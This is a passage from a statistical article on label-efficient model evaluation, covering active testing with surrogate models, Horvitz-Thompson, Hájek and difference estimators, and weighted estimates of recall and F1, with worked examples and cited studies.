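They recommend a geometric mixture, π_i ∝ (surrogate's π_i)^(1−ρ), over the linear one because it gave the largest effective sample size of the three mixtures they compared on survey data. For losses of 0 and 1, if the surrogate's probabilities are proportional to p_i, the geometric mixture with ρ = 0.5 is exactly the square-root rule. In the running example, ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 both give 3.55 points and ρ = 0.5 gives 2.98, so mixing can improve on both ends even if the surrogate's predictions are perfect. This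 may explain part of the gain in one of their experiments, which started from probabilities proportional to the predicted chance of error. However, the geometric mixture sets no minimum probability. At ρ = 0.5, an item with a surrogate probability of one in a million ends up near 0.0003, while the linear mixture would give it 0.05.

Li and colleagues tested the method on approval of Joe Biden's messaging in a Pew survey, on age and income in census data, and on three text-labelling tasks where GPT-4o supplied predictions and confidence scores. They ran 500 trials in each setting. Sampling based on GPT-4o's confidence scores often gave wide intervals, because the model was overconfident and some items got tiny probabilities. The robust version was essentially never worse than uniform sampling or the unmixed design, and was sometimes much better than both. Its results depend on the limit in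 step 2, and a poor choice can put the design too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

### Surrogates for language models

Kossen and colleagues got their best results with surrogates that differed from the model under test, and in some experiments they retrained the surrogate as labels came in. Retraining is impractical for a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples into the surrogate's prompt and then kept the surrogate fixed. They evaluated 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on sentiment, subjectivity, financial news and hate speech classification, with budgets of up to 400 labels. They again sampled items in proportion to their expected loss, here cross-entropy. The median reduction in squared error compared with uniform sampling was 32%, which means reaching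 the same error with roughly a third fewer labels.

The surrogate can be much smaller than the target. The 7-billion-parameter model worked well as a surrogate for the one with 70 billion, and so did the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Berrada and colleagues also got good results when they sampled by the surrogate's own uncertainty, without first running the target model on the whole pool, which matters when running the model costs more than labelling. On MMLU, a harder set of exam questions, the method beat uniform sampling in most settings but not in the hardest one.

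Wrong labels caused the clearest failure, which came on the movie review dataset SST-2 with the 70-billion-parameter model as both surrogate and target. Of the 45 reviews on which the model had the highest loss, 75% had the wrong label. The surrogate was correctly confident about the mislabeled reviews, so they got small sampling probabilities. When one did enter the sample, its wrong label produced a large loss, which was then multiplied by a large weight. Removing 136 high-loss reviews from the pool fixed the problem. A better surrogate is not always safer, since the smaller one had worked without any filtering.

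These results are for classification scored by cross-entropy. For models whose written answers are marked right or wrong, Liu and colleagues found that the same approach did not beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks, whether they measured the surrogate's uncertainty over words or over meanings. They attribute this to the weights, which become huge when the surrogate is confident about a question that the target gets wrong. The sampling rule may also be at fault, because probabilities proportional to expected loss are a poor choice for right-or-wrong marks even when the surrogate is accurate.

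Their alternative uses Neyman allocation. A small model answers each question ten times, and the evaluator groups the questions into five strata by how much the answers vary, with one stratum for questions on which all ten agree. The number of labels in each stratum is proportional to

N_h × (√(c_h(1 − c_h)) + 0.75),

where c_h is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. The square root is at most 0.5, so the added 0.75 is a strong floor. No stratum gets more than 1.67 times the sampling rate of another.

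This cautious design reached the precision of uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, with GPT-5.4 as the target and GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate, 22 labels gave the same precision as 30 uniformly sampled ones. On a cleaned version of MMLU, the design's mean squared error averaged 84% of uniform sampling's, compared with 91% for allocation in proportion to stratum size and 83% for Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations. Better estimates of how much the losses vary within these strata would therefore help very little, and any substantial further improvement would have to come from better strata.

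Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Testing*, report larger gains on multiple-choice questions. Uncertainty is hard to compare between questions with different answer options, so they turn each question into a true-or-false statement using the model's second-choice answer, then sample by the model's uncertainty about that statement. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on two medical question sets and one school science set, with sample sizes from 5% to 50% of each pool. Compared with random sampling, their best rule lowered the squared error, averaged over sample sizes and combined across the three sets, by 39.6%, while sampling by plain uncertainty raised it by 88%.

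The evidence for the best rule is thin, since the figures average only ten runs and the rule was the best of nine candidates on the same data. It is also unclear why the rule works. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that it down-weights items on which the model is deceptively confident, but the formula they print does the opposite, scoring an item at 0.69 when the model is undecided and at 2.3 when the model is 99% sure. The formula does keep every score at 0.69 or above, which may be what helped. In a separate test, they sampled from clusters of similar questions, which made some probabilities extremely small. On one medical set, the weighted estimate then had three times the error of the plain average.

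### Several models on one sample

The best design for the first model in the running example is worse than uniform sampling for the second, which fails 60 hard items and 100 easy ones. The second model's standard error is 3.93 points under that design and 3.79 under uniform sampling. An evaluator who wants one design for both models can minimise the sum of the two variances, which gives π_i ∝ √(p_i + p_i′), where p_i′ is the second model's probability of error on item i. The standard errors are then 3.04 and 3.76 points, both lower than under uniform sampling. The formula extends to any number of models, with one term under the square root for each.

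An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is better needs to estimate the average difference between their losses. For losses of 0 and 1, the squared difference is 1 when exactly one model is right and 0 otherwise, so the best π_i is proportional to the square root of the probability that exactly one model is right on item i.

When labels are the main cost, the evaluator can run both models on the whole pool before labelling anything. Items on which the models give the same answer have the same loss for both, so they cannot affect the difference and their π can be zero. Suppose the two models answer 250 items differently, and exactly one of them is right on 230 of these. With about 100 labels spread over the whole pool, the estimated difference has a standard error of 4.5 points. If all the labels go to the 250 disagreements, π is 0.4 for each and the standard error is 1.9 points.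 The true difference is 2 points, so even this design would often fail to show which model is better. The sample also cannot be used to estimate either model's own score, because it never includes items on which the models agree.

In *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer derive the sampling distribution that maximises the power of a statistical test comparing two models' error rates, and so minimises the chance of picking the worse model on a fixed labelling budget.

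## Normalised weights and ratio metrics such as recall

Under Poisson sampling, the running example's estimated accuracy has a standard error of 10.8 points, against 3.0 for its estimated error rate.

The difference arises because the weights do not add up to N. Let

W = (1/N) Σ 1/π_i, summed over the sampled items.

W averages 1 over repeated draws, but in the example its standard deviation is 0.112. The Horvitz-Thompson estimates of the error rate and the accuracy add up to W, so estimating accuracy by weighting the correct answers gives W − L̂, and nearly all the variation in W carries over to that estimate. Estimates for more than two outcomes can also fail to add up to 1. In simulated clinical trials with missing data, *Estimation and Inference for Win Measures with Multiple Ordinal Endpoints* (2026) found that Horvitz-Thompson estimates of the share of patients in each outcome category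 had totals up to 5.5 percentage points away from 100%.

The Hájek estimator removes the problem by dividing by the sum of the weights:

L̂_H = L̂ / W = Σ (ℓ_i / π_i) / Σ (1 / π_i), with both sums over the sampled items.

For the earlier sample of 105 items, W is 1.08. Dividing by W changes the estimates from 14.8% and 93.2% to 13.7% and 86.3%, which add up to 100%. Over repeated draws, both normalised estimates have a standard error of about 3.0 points.

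The Hájek estimator also works when N is unknown, or when the evaluator knows the inclusion probabilities only up to a common factor, because the factor cancels. Under simple random and stratified sampling W is always 1, so the two estimators are identical. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that they also agree if the analyst rescales the weights to sum to N.

### The size of the bias

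The Hájek estimator is a ratio of two random quantities, so it is not exactly unbiased. By definition L̂_H × W = L̂, and L̂ averages L over repeated draws. Since W averages 1, the covariance of L̂_H and W is L − E[L̂_H], which gives

bias = E[L̂_H] − L = −Cov(L̂_H, W).

A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the bias is at most the standard deviation of W times the standard error of the estimate. In the example, this limit is 11% of the standard error. Both standard deviations usually shrink like 1/√n, so the bias shrinks like 1/n, the rate that *Worth Weighting?* gives for independent inclusion. The bias in the example is about +0.09 points and the standard error is 3.0. With a pool and sample ten times larger, the bias is about 0.009 points and the standard error is 0.95.

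### The variance

The error of the Hájek estimate can be written as

L̂_H − L = (1/W) × (1/N) Σ (ℓ_i − L)/π_i, summed over the sampled items.

In a large sample W is close to 1, and dropping it leaves a Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the average of ℓ_i − L. The variance formulas for any design therefore apply with ℓ_i − L in place of ℓ_i. For Poisson sampling,

Var(L̂_H) ≈ (1/N²) Σ (ℓ_i − L)² (1 − π_i)/π_i.

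In the running example, the sum is 895, compared with 900 for Horvitz-Thompson. For accuracy, every difference changes sign but its square stays the same, so the variance is the same.

| Design and estimator | Error rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, Horvitz-Thompson | 3.0 | 10.8 |
| Poisson, Hájek | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Conditional Poisson, Horvitz-Thompson | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| Conditional Poisson, Hájek | 3.0 | 3.0 |

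### When Horvitz-Thompson is still better

Under conditional Poisson sampling, Horvitz-Thompson estimates the error rate more precisely than Hájek. Its advantage is largest when the sample size is fixed and the losses are roughly proportional to π_i. Suppose the evaluator wants the average cost per answer, where each hard item costs 4 cents and each easy item costs 1 cent. The inclusion probabilities have the same 4-to-1 ratio, so ℓ_i/π_i is 16 cents for every item. With exactly 100 items, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 100 × 16/1,000 = 1.6 cents in every sample, which is the true average. The Hájek estimate has a standard error of 0.09 cents because the mix of hard and easy items varies between samples.

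With Poisson sampling the sample size varies too, and Horvitz-Thompson loses even in this case, with a standard error of 0.15 cents against 0.09. Comparing the two variance formulas shows that Hájek is better under Poisson sampling whenever

Σ ℓ_i v_i / Σ v_i > L/2, where v_i = (1 − π_i)/π_i.

The left side is an average loss that gives most weight to rarely sampled items. For the error rate in the running example it is 7.1%, just above L/2 = 7%, so the two estimators have nearly the same standard error. For the other model from the first section, with 60 hard errors and 100 easy ones, the left side is 13.3% and L/2 is 8%, and the Hájek estimator lowers the standard error from 4.1 to 3.8 points. Horvitz-Thompson has the lower standard error only if the losses are concentrated on the items that the evaluator samples most often.

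### Basu's elephants

The best-known criticism of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is a story by Debabrata Basu, *The Circus Example* (1971). A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of his 50 elephants by weighing only one. Three years ago, one of them, Sambo, had the herd's average weight, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this method is biased, so they compromise by choosing the elephant at random, with probability 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4,900 for each of the other 49.

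The draw selects Sambo, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is Sambo's weight times 100/99, or about the weight of one elephant. If the draw had selected Jumbo, the big elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

The estimator is still unbiased. If all the elephants weigh the same, the true total is the weight of 50 elephants, and the estimate is 1.01 elephants in 99% of draws and 4,900 in the other 1%, which averages to 50. The standard error is about 487 elephants. *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011) plots the estimates for such a herd and shows that no possible sample gives one near the truth. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, count the story among the estimator's "weak paradoxes".

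The estimate is poor because the selection probabilities vary by a factor of 4,851 while the elephants' weights are all similar. Jaroslav Hájek replied to Basu in the same 1971 volume and proposed dividing by the sum of the sampling weights. With a sample of one, the probability then cancels, and the estimated total is 50 times the weight of the selected elephant, as the owner originally intended.

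Hájek's estimator works here because Sambo's weight is close to the average. If Sambo weighed twice the average, the estimate would be about twice the true total in 99% of draws. The estimator's bias shrinks like 1/n, so it can be large when n is 1.

An evaluator is in a similar position whenever a sample designed for one metric is used to estimate another. Accuracy in the running example is a mild case, since most correct answers are on the items with the lowest probabilities. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, give a more extreme example with ten units that all have the value 1. Nine have an inclusion probability of 0.5 and the tenth has 0.00001. In a sample with four of the nine, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is 0.8, and adding the tenth unit raises it to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate is 1 in both cases.

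### Adaptive normalisation

Khan and Ugander revive a family of estimators that Hale Trotter and John Tukey proposed in the 1950s for computer simulations:

L̂ / ((1 − λ) + λW).

Setting λ = 0 gives the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and λ = 1 gives the Hájek estimator, but λ can take other values, including values above 1. In large samples under Poisson sampling, the variance is (1/N²) Σ (ℓ_i − λL)² v_i, which is lowest when λL equals the weighted average Σ ℓ_i v_i / Σ v_i. In the running example, the best λ is 0.51 for the error rate and 1.08 for accuracy, and both give a standard error of 2.9 points.

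The best λ depends on L and other unknown quantities, so it has to come from the sample. In Khan and Ugander's simulations, plugging in a single estimate of it was sometimes worse than plain Horvitz-Thompson. They therefore re-estimate λ and the average in turn until neither changes, and show that the result has a simple form:

L̂ + β̂(1 − W), where β̂ = Σ [ℓ_i(1 − π_i)/π_i²] / Σ [(1 − π_i)/π_i²], over the sampled items.

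For the sample of 105 items, β̂ is 0.074, so the estimated error rate is 0.148 − 0.074 × 0.08, or 14.2%, and the estimated accuracy is 85.8%. Khan and Ugander prove that when items are included independently, this estimator's large-sample variance is never higher than that of the Horvitz-Thompson or Hájek estimator.

The gain over Hájek is only about 0.1 points here, and β̂ depends heavily on the two or three easy errors in the sample. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, notes that all these estimators subtract some multiple of W − 1 from the Horvitz-Thompson estimate, and looks for corrections that use the sampling indicators differently. But under Poisson sampling, the best such correction approaches a multiple of W − 1 as the pool grows. Hájek is therefore a sensible default with Poisson sampling. Bigger improvements have to come from predictions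 that differ between items, which the next section covers.

### Precision, recall and F1

Many evaluations concern a model that flags items, such as a filter for harmful messages. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, and *recall* is the share of positive items that the model flags. Let TP be the number of positives that the model flags, FP the number of negatives it flags and FN the number of positives it misses. Then

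precision = TP/(TP + FP), recall = TP/(TP + FN), F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

Precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1, are all ratios computed from the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The evaluator estimates each count by adding up the weights of the sampled items of that kind, then divides. Each estimated metric is a ratio of two Horvitz-Thompson totals and, like the Hájek estimator, is consistent but slightly biased.

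Suppose a model flags 200 of 10,000 items, and 120 of these are positive. The other 9,800 items include 80 more positives. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.6. The evaluator samples flagged items with π = 0.5 and the others with π = 0.05.

| Group | Items | Positives | π | Weight | Expected items in sample | Expected positives in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 120 | 0.5 | 2 | 100 | 60 |
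| Not flagged | 9,800 | 80 | 0.05 | 20 | 490 | 4 |

Without weights, the estimated recall is 60/64, or 0.94, because the sample contains half of the positives that the model found but only a twentieth of those it missed. With weights of 2 for each found positive and 20 for each missed one, the 60 found count as 120 and the 4 missed count as 80, so the estimated recall is 120/200 = 0.6.

The weighted estimate equals the true value only if the sample contains the expected four missed positives. The table shows the estimate for other numbers of missed positives, assuming the rest of the sample is as expected.

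| Missed positives in sample | Plain recall | Weighted recall | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

About 44% of samples contain either two or fewer missed positives or six or more. About one in 60 contains none, so a model that misses 40% of positives appears to have perfect recall. The plain estimate barely changes, but it is wrong in every row.

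The variance follows from the same approximation as before. For a ratio of totals A/B with true value R, where item i adds a_i to A and b_i to B, Poisson sampling gives

Var ≈ (1/B²) Σ (a_i − R b_i)² (1 − π_i)/π_i.

For recall, a_i − R b_i is 0.4 for the positives the model found, −0.6 for those it missed and zero for all negatives. The standard error is 11.9 points, and the 80 missed positives account for 97% of the variance. The estimate is also about 2 points too high on average. This bias is much larger than in the running example because so few missed positives enter the sample.

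Precision is easier to estimate, with a standard error of 3.5 points, because it involves only flagged items. Dividing by the known total of 200 flagged items instead of the estimated total raises the standard error to 5.5 points. The number of flagged items in the sample varies, and only dividing by the estimated total cancels that variation.

### Do the weights work on real data?

Wadekar and Reiter (2024), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, tested weighted recall in a simulation where they knew the true recall. They pooled three years of a US drug-use survey into a population of 116,761 people and drew 500 samples of 10,000, sampling people over 65 at about four times the rate of people under 50. In each sample, they trained classifiers on 80% of the records to predict illicit drug use and evaluated them on the rest.

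| Classifier | Recall in population | Plain estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47.7% | 42.6% | 47.8% |
| Random forest | 46.0% | 39.9% | 44.4% |
| Random forest, balanced training data | 67.0% | 60.2% | 65.0% |

The weights removed the bias for logistic regression but not all of it for the random forests. One likely reason is that the population figures include the 8,000 people each classifier was trained on. Random forests tend to do much better on their training data, which inflates their population figures, while logistic regression can memorise much less.

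Weighting can also reverse a conclusion. Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, evaluated a model that forecasts rain over Germany up to 30 minutes ahead. They built two test sets of 122,644 sequences each, one sampled uniformly and one that favoured rainy cases, with known sampling probabilities. For each set they computed the *frequency bias*, (TP + FP)/(TP + FN), which is the area where the model forecasts rain divided by the area where rain falls. For rain of at least light intensity, it was 1.54 on the uniform set, meaning the model forecast too much rain, but 0.69 on the rainy set, meaning it forecast too little. After weighting, the rainy set also gave 1.54.

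### Rare classes

In the example with 10,000 items, the uneven design scores about 590 items and estimates recall with a standard error of 11.9 points, compared with 13.8 for a uniform sample of the same size. The gain is small because the model's flag gives little information about where its missed positives are. If a surrogate could pick out 1,000 unflagged items that contain 72 of the 80 missed positives, scoring 100 flagged items, 300 of those 1,000 and 190 of the other unflagged items would lower the standard error to 7.2 points with the same number of labels.

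Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, derived the sampling rule that minimises the large-sample variance for F1 and related metrics. It is the square-root rule from the previous section, with a_i − R b_i in place of the loss. Let p_i now be the probability that item i is truly positive, and F the true F1. The best probability of drawing item i is proportional to

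- √((1 − F)² p_i + F²(1 − p_i)/4) if the model flags the item,
- (F/2) √p_i if it does not.

With the example's average rates, the rule samples a flagged item about 13 times as often as an unflagged one, close to the ratio of 10 above. Sawade and colleagues did not know F or p_i in advance, so they used the model's own predicted probabilities. In his thesis, *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models* (2013), Sawade reports that the advantage over uniform sampling is greatest when one class is much rarer than the other.

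Marchant and Rubinstein's *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017) studies entity resolution, the task of finding records in two databases that refer to the same person, product or paper. Nearly all pairs of records are non-matches. One of the paper's pools had 53,753 pairs of product listings and only 50 matches, so 5,000 uniform draws would include about five matches.

Their method, OASIS, groups the pairs by the similarity score that the matching system gives them. It estimates the share of matches in each group from the labels so far, and updates the sampling rule above as new labels arrive. The rule alone can give some pairs no chance of being sampled, in which case the estimate need not converge to the true F1. Marchant and Rubinstein therefore mix in a small share of uniform sampling, and prove that the estimates of precision, recall and F1 are then consistent.

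The experiments compared OASIS with uniform sampling, stratified sampling and Sawade and colleagues' rule, running each method 1,000 times on six pools. OASIS reduced the number of labels needed for a given accuracy by up to 83%, with the largest reduction in a pool that had more than 3,000 non-matches for every match. On the pool of product listings, after 5,000 labels, its estimates of F1 were about ten times as precise as those from Sawade and colleagues' rule, which cannot correct poor similarity scores as labels come in. Stratified sampling with the same rate in every group was hardly better than uniform sampling.

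The gains depend on how rare matches are. With 48 non-matches per match, OASIS was no better than its competitors, and on a pool of tweets with balanced classes all the methods performed alike. Uniform sampling made up only 0.1% of the sampling distribution in the experiments, so a match in a group that OASIS has wrongly judged to have almost no matches can get up to 1,000 times the weight it would have under uniform sampling. One such match could badly distort an estimate. In 2021 Marchant and Rubinstein extended the approach to a wider family of metrics and proved a central limit theorem for the estimates.

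### Search engines

Search evaluation has the same shortage of positives, because only a few of the millions of documents in a collection are relevant to a query. A standard metric, *average precision*, takes the precision of the results down to each relevant document's rank and averages these values over all relevant documents. Its numerator is a sum over pairs of relevant documents, so an evaluator who samples documents has to divide each pair's term by the probability of drawing both. The denominator, the number of relevant documents, can be estimated with an ordinary weighted total.

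Javed Aslam, Virgil Pavlu and Emine Yilmaz used random sampling in this way in 2006. They favoured documents that the competing search systems ranked highly, and tested the method on data from TREC, a long-running series of search competitions in which assessors judge large pools of documents. Their estimates were highly accurate with as few as 4% of the usual judgments. The samples also worked well for search systems that had not helped choose the documents, which matters because test collections are usually reused to evaluate later systems.

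## Combining the weights with predicted scores

An evaluator who sets the sampling probabilities by guessing which items the model will fail can also use those guesses in the estimate. Guesses are easy to make, so the evaluator can make one for every item in the pool and average them. The scored items are then needed only to estimate how far off that average is.

### The difference estimator

Let g_i be the predicted loss of item i, and G the average prediction over all N items. The difference estimator is

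L̂_D = G + (1/N) Σ (ℓ_i − g_i)/π_i, summed over the sampled items.

The second term is a Horvitz-Thompson estimate with the prediction error ℓ_i − g_i in place of the loss. Its average over repeated draws is therefore the average prediction error over the pool, L − G, and adding G gives L.

The proof holds even if the predictions are poor, but they must not depend on which items the design selected. The safest way to ensure this is to fix them before drawing the sample. If an evaluator instead trains the predictor on the sampled items and it memorises their losses, every prediction error in the sample is zero. The correction is then also zero, and the estimate is just the average prediction, with whatever bias that has. The usual remedy is to split the sample into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

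Positivity also becomes stricter, because every item whose predicted loss is not exactly correct now needs π_i above zero, even if the model answers the item correctly. A prediction of 0.05 never equals a loss of 0 or 1, so every item with such a prediction must have some chance of selection.

The earlier variance formulas apply with ℓ_i − g_i in place of ℓ_i. For Poisson sampling,

Var(L̂_D) = (1/N²) Σ (ℓ_i − g_i)² (1 − π_i)/π_i.

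The table applies this to three predictors in the running example, with π = 0.25 for hard items and 0.0625 for easy ones. The middle columns show how much each group adds to the sum.

| Predicted loss | Hard items | Easy items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 if hard, 0.05 if easy | 150 | 570 | 2.7 |
| 0 for every item | 300 | 600 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 for every item | 246 | 9,240 | 9.7 |

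Predicting zero error for every item gives back the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which amounts to guessing that the model gets everything right. For a model with 86% accuracy this is a decent guess, so knowing the true error rate of each group lowers the standard error only from 3.0 to 2.7 points.

The third predictor guesses 0.9 for every item, which is a terrible prediction, but the estimate is still unbiased. In the earlier sample of 105 items, with 25 hard errors and 3 easy ones, the first two predictors give estimates of 14.4% and 14.8%. The third starts from 90% and subtracts a correction of 82.4 points, which leaves 7.6%. The weights in this sample add up to 1,080 instead of 1,000, so the correction removes 8% more than the 90 points the prediction added. Under simple random or stratified sampling, the total weight never varies, so a constant prediction cancels exactly and does no harm.

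### Three names for one estimator

Researchers in three fields arrived at this formula separately, as Skalnes and Oberst point out. In 1976 Cassel, Särndal and Wretman introduced it to survey sampling, where statisticians call it the generalised difference estimator. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed *augmented inverse-probability weighting* in 1994 for regressions in which some explanatory variables are missing for part of the data. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed *prediction-powered inference* to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the formulas are algebraically identical for an average.

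The fields differ mainly in what they take as known. In missing-data problems nobody chose the inclusion probabilities, so the analyst has to model them. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2007) explains that the estimate is consistent if either the model of the probabilities or the model of the outcomes is correct. An evaluator who designed the sample knows the probabilities, so the estimate is consistent even if the outcome model is wrong. In prediction-powered inference, the target is usually the population score, so the variance also includes the error from the pool being a sample of that population.

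An evaluator who compares two models has to estimate the correction separately for each one. Suppose a language model acting as judge predicts the losses of both models, and it understates the first model's error rate by 2 points and the second's by 5. A single correction estimated from the pooled answers raises both estimated error rates by the same amount, so the estimated gap between the models is 3 points off, however many answers people grade. Mozer derives this bias for the two arms of a randomised trial, but the algebra is the same for two models.

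### Scaling the predictions

A natural protection against a bad predictor is to multiply its predictions by a factor λ:

L̂ + λ(G − Ĝ), where Ĝ = (1/N) Σ g_i/π_i over the sampled items.

Setting λ = 0 gives Horvitz-Thompson and λ = 1 gives the difference estimator. Under Poisson sampling the variance is lowest at

λ = Σ ℓ_i g_i v_i / Σ g_i² v_i, with v_i = (1 − π_i)/π_i as before.

For the predictor built from the known group error rates, this multiplier is exactly 1. For the constant prediction of 0.9, it is 0.079, which scales the prediction to 0.071 and reduces the standard error from 9.7 points to 2.9.

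Under simple random sampling, the best λ is the covariance of losses and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that, for a fixed pool, this λ reduces the estimate's variance to 1 − ρ² times its value without predictions, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and losses. In the running example, ρ is 0.52 for the group error rates, so 73% of the variance remains and the standard error falls from 3.3 to 2.8 points. Halving the standard error would require a correlation of 0.87, which is hard to reach when predicting individual mistakes.

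The evaluator doesn't know the best λ and normally estimates it from the scored items. The resulting score estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased, because λ̂ and Ĝ come from the same sample and can be correlated. The bias is −Cov(λ̂, Ĝ). The Hájek estimator is the special case where every item's prediction is 1 and λ̂ = L̂/W, and its bias also usually shrinks like 1/n. To keep the estimate exactly unbiased, the evaluator can fix λ in advance, using a value from an earlier release of the model.

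Survey statisticians call the fitted version the generalised regression estimator, and machine learning researchers call it PPI++. Kawano and colleagues compared it with the other two on 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover 34 task types from five benchmarks, including the mathematics set MATH. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on each task type from a 10% sample, about 27 questions per type. They tried three predictions of whether phi-4 would get a question right: the result of a small model specialised in mathematics, the result of a small general model, and the share of earlier models that answered correctly. The table shows the root-mean-square error in percentage points over 100 repeated samples.

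| Prediction | Correlation with phi-4's results | Horvitz-Thompson | Difference estimator | Scaled predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model's result | 0.31 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| General model's result | 0.33 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Share of earlier models correct | 0.61 | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

With the two weak predictions, the difference estimator was nearly 30% worse than ignoring the predictions altogether. Expanding the variance of ℓ_i − g_i shows why. Under uniform sampling, unscaled predictions help only if

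ρ > (standard deviation of the predictions)/(2 × standard deviation of the losses).

When predicted and actual scores are both right-or-wrong results with a similar spread, their correlation has to exceed about 0.5 for the predictions to reduce the error. Scaling the weak predictions down to about a third stopped them from increasing the error, but left almost no gain. The strong prediction reduced the error by only 10%, less than its correlation of 0.61 would suggest. Part of that correlation probably reflects differences between task types, which the sample already accounted for because it was stratified by type.

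A judge model's predictions can also be weak. On the PRISM conversations, GPT-5 nano's predictions of user ratings correlated at 0.40 with the actual ratings. Using these predictions lowered the error from 2.51 to 2.42 points on the 100-point scale. Adding simple facts about the conversation, such as the length of the response, lowered it further to 2.15.

Better calibration of the predictions can help, but only if the adjustment is nonlinear. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that, in large samples, a linear adjustment (one that only stretches or shifts the predictions) learned from other tasks adds nothing to what λ already does. They use isotonic regression, which fits a curve that can flatten or jump but never falls.

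### Sampling in proportion to the prediction error

The derivation of the square-root rule goes through as before, with the squared prediction error in place of the squared loss. The part of the variance that depends on the design is Σ E[(ℓ_i − g_i)²]/π_i, so for a fixed expected sample size the best probabilities are

π_i ∝ √E[(ℓ_i − g_i)²].

If the loss is 0 or 1 and g_i equals the true probability of an error, p_i, the expected squared error is p_i(1 − p_i), and the rule becomes

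π_i ∝ √(p_i(1 − p_i)).

These are the same relative sampling rates as under Neyman allocation. With predicted scores, an item the model is sure to fail needs no label because the prediction already accounts for it. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) prove in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* that the new rule is also optimal when questions are drawn with replacement. They also update p_i as results come in, which the next section describes.

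The table gives standard errors for the running example under Poisson sampling, with 100 items expected and the group error rates as predictions.

| Probabilities | π, hard | π, easy | Horvitz-Thompson | Difference estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.55 | 2.81 |
| ∝ √p_i | 0.221 | 0.070 | 2.98 | 2.61 |
| ∝ √(p_i(1 − p_i)) | 0.182 | 0.079 | 3.02 | 2.58 |

Here, using the predicted scores in the estimate improves precision more than using them to set the sampling probabilities. Sampling items with equal probabilities and using the predictions in the estimate is more precise than the best uneven design whose estimate doesn't use them. Using the predictions for both gives an error of 2.58 points, about the same as a simple random sample of 153 items without predictions.

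Confident but wrong predictions are still dangerous, as in the Trump approval survey, and mixing in some uniform sampling still protects against them.

### How many labels this saves

In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) combined the two uses of predictions for machine learning, and the robust sampling method of Li and colleagues builds on their work. Zrnic and Candès compared their method with two baselines on three datasets. One baseline used no predictions, and the other used predictions but sampled uniformly. The table shows the share of labels that their method saved at the same interval width.

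| Quantity estimated | Saving over no predictions | Saving over predictions with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging (Pew survey) | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging (same survey) | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation of income to age in California (census data) | about 80% | over 60% |
| Odds ratio for two protein properties (AlphaFold) | over 75% | 20–25% |

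In the survey and protein experiments, as in the running example, most of the saving comes from the predictions and less from the uneven sampling. The first column makes the method look better than it is, though, because in the survey and census experiments Zrnic and Candès trained the predictor on half of the data, and the label budget does not include that half.

For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès also round the prediction to the more likely answer and sample in proportion to the chance that this answer is wrong. Rounding discards information. In the running example, it would make the prediction 0 for every easy item and bring the standard error back to 3.0 points. Like Kossen and colleagues' rule for accuracy, the sampling rule lacks the square root, so it is no better than uniform sampling when the probabilities are accurate. They also mix in some uniform sampling as a safeguard.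 As with Li and colleagues' mixtures, the mixing itself can lower the variance, so it may account for much of the 25%.

In another experiment, with a predictor trained on only ten labelled survey responses, uneven sampling needed roughly a sixth more labels than uniform sampling with the same predictor to reach the same interval width. When the predictor was retrained as labels arrived, uneven sampling needed about 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

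### Predictions or strata

An evaluator can also use the predictions by grouping items with similar predictions and sampling from each group. If all items within each group have the same prediction, the difference estimator gives the same estimate as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. This is because each group's weights add up to the group's size, which makes G and Ĝ equal in every sample. In the running example, the stratified design has a standard error of 2.7 points whether or not the estimate uses the group error rates.

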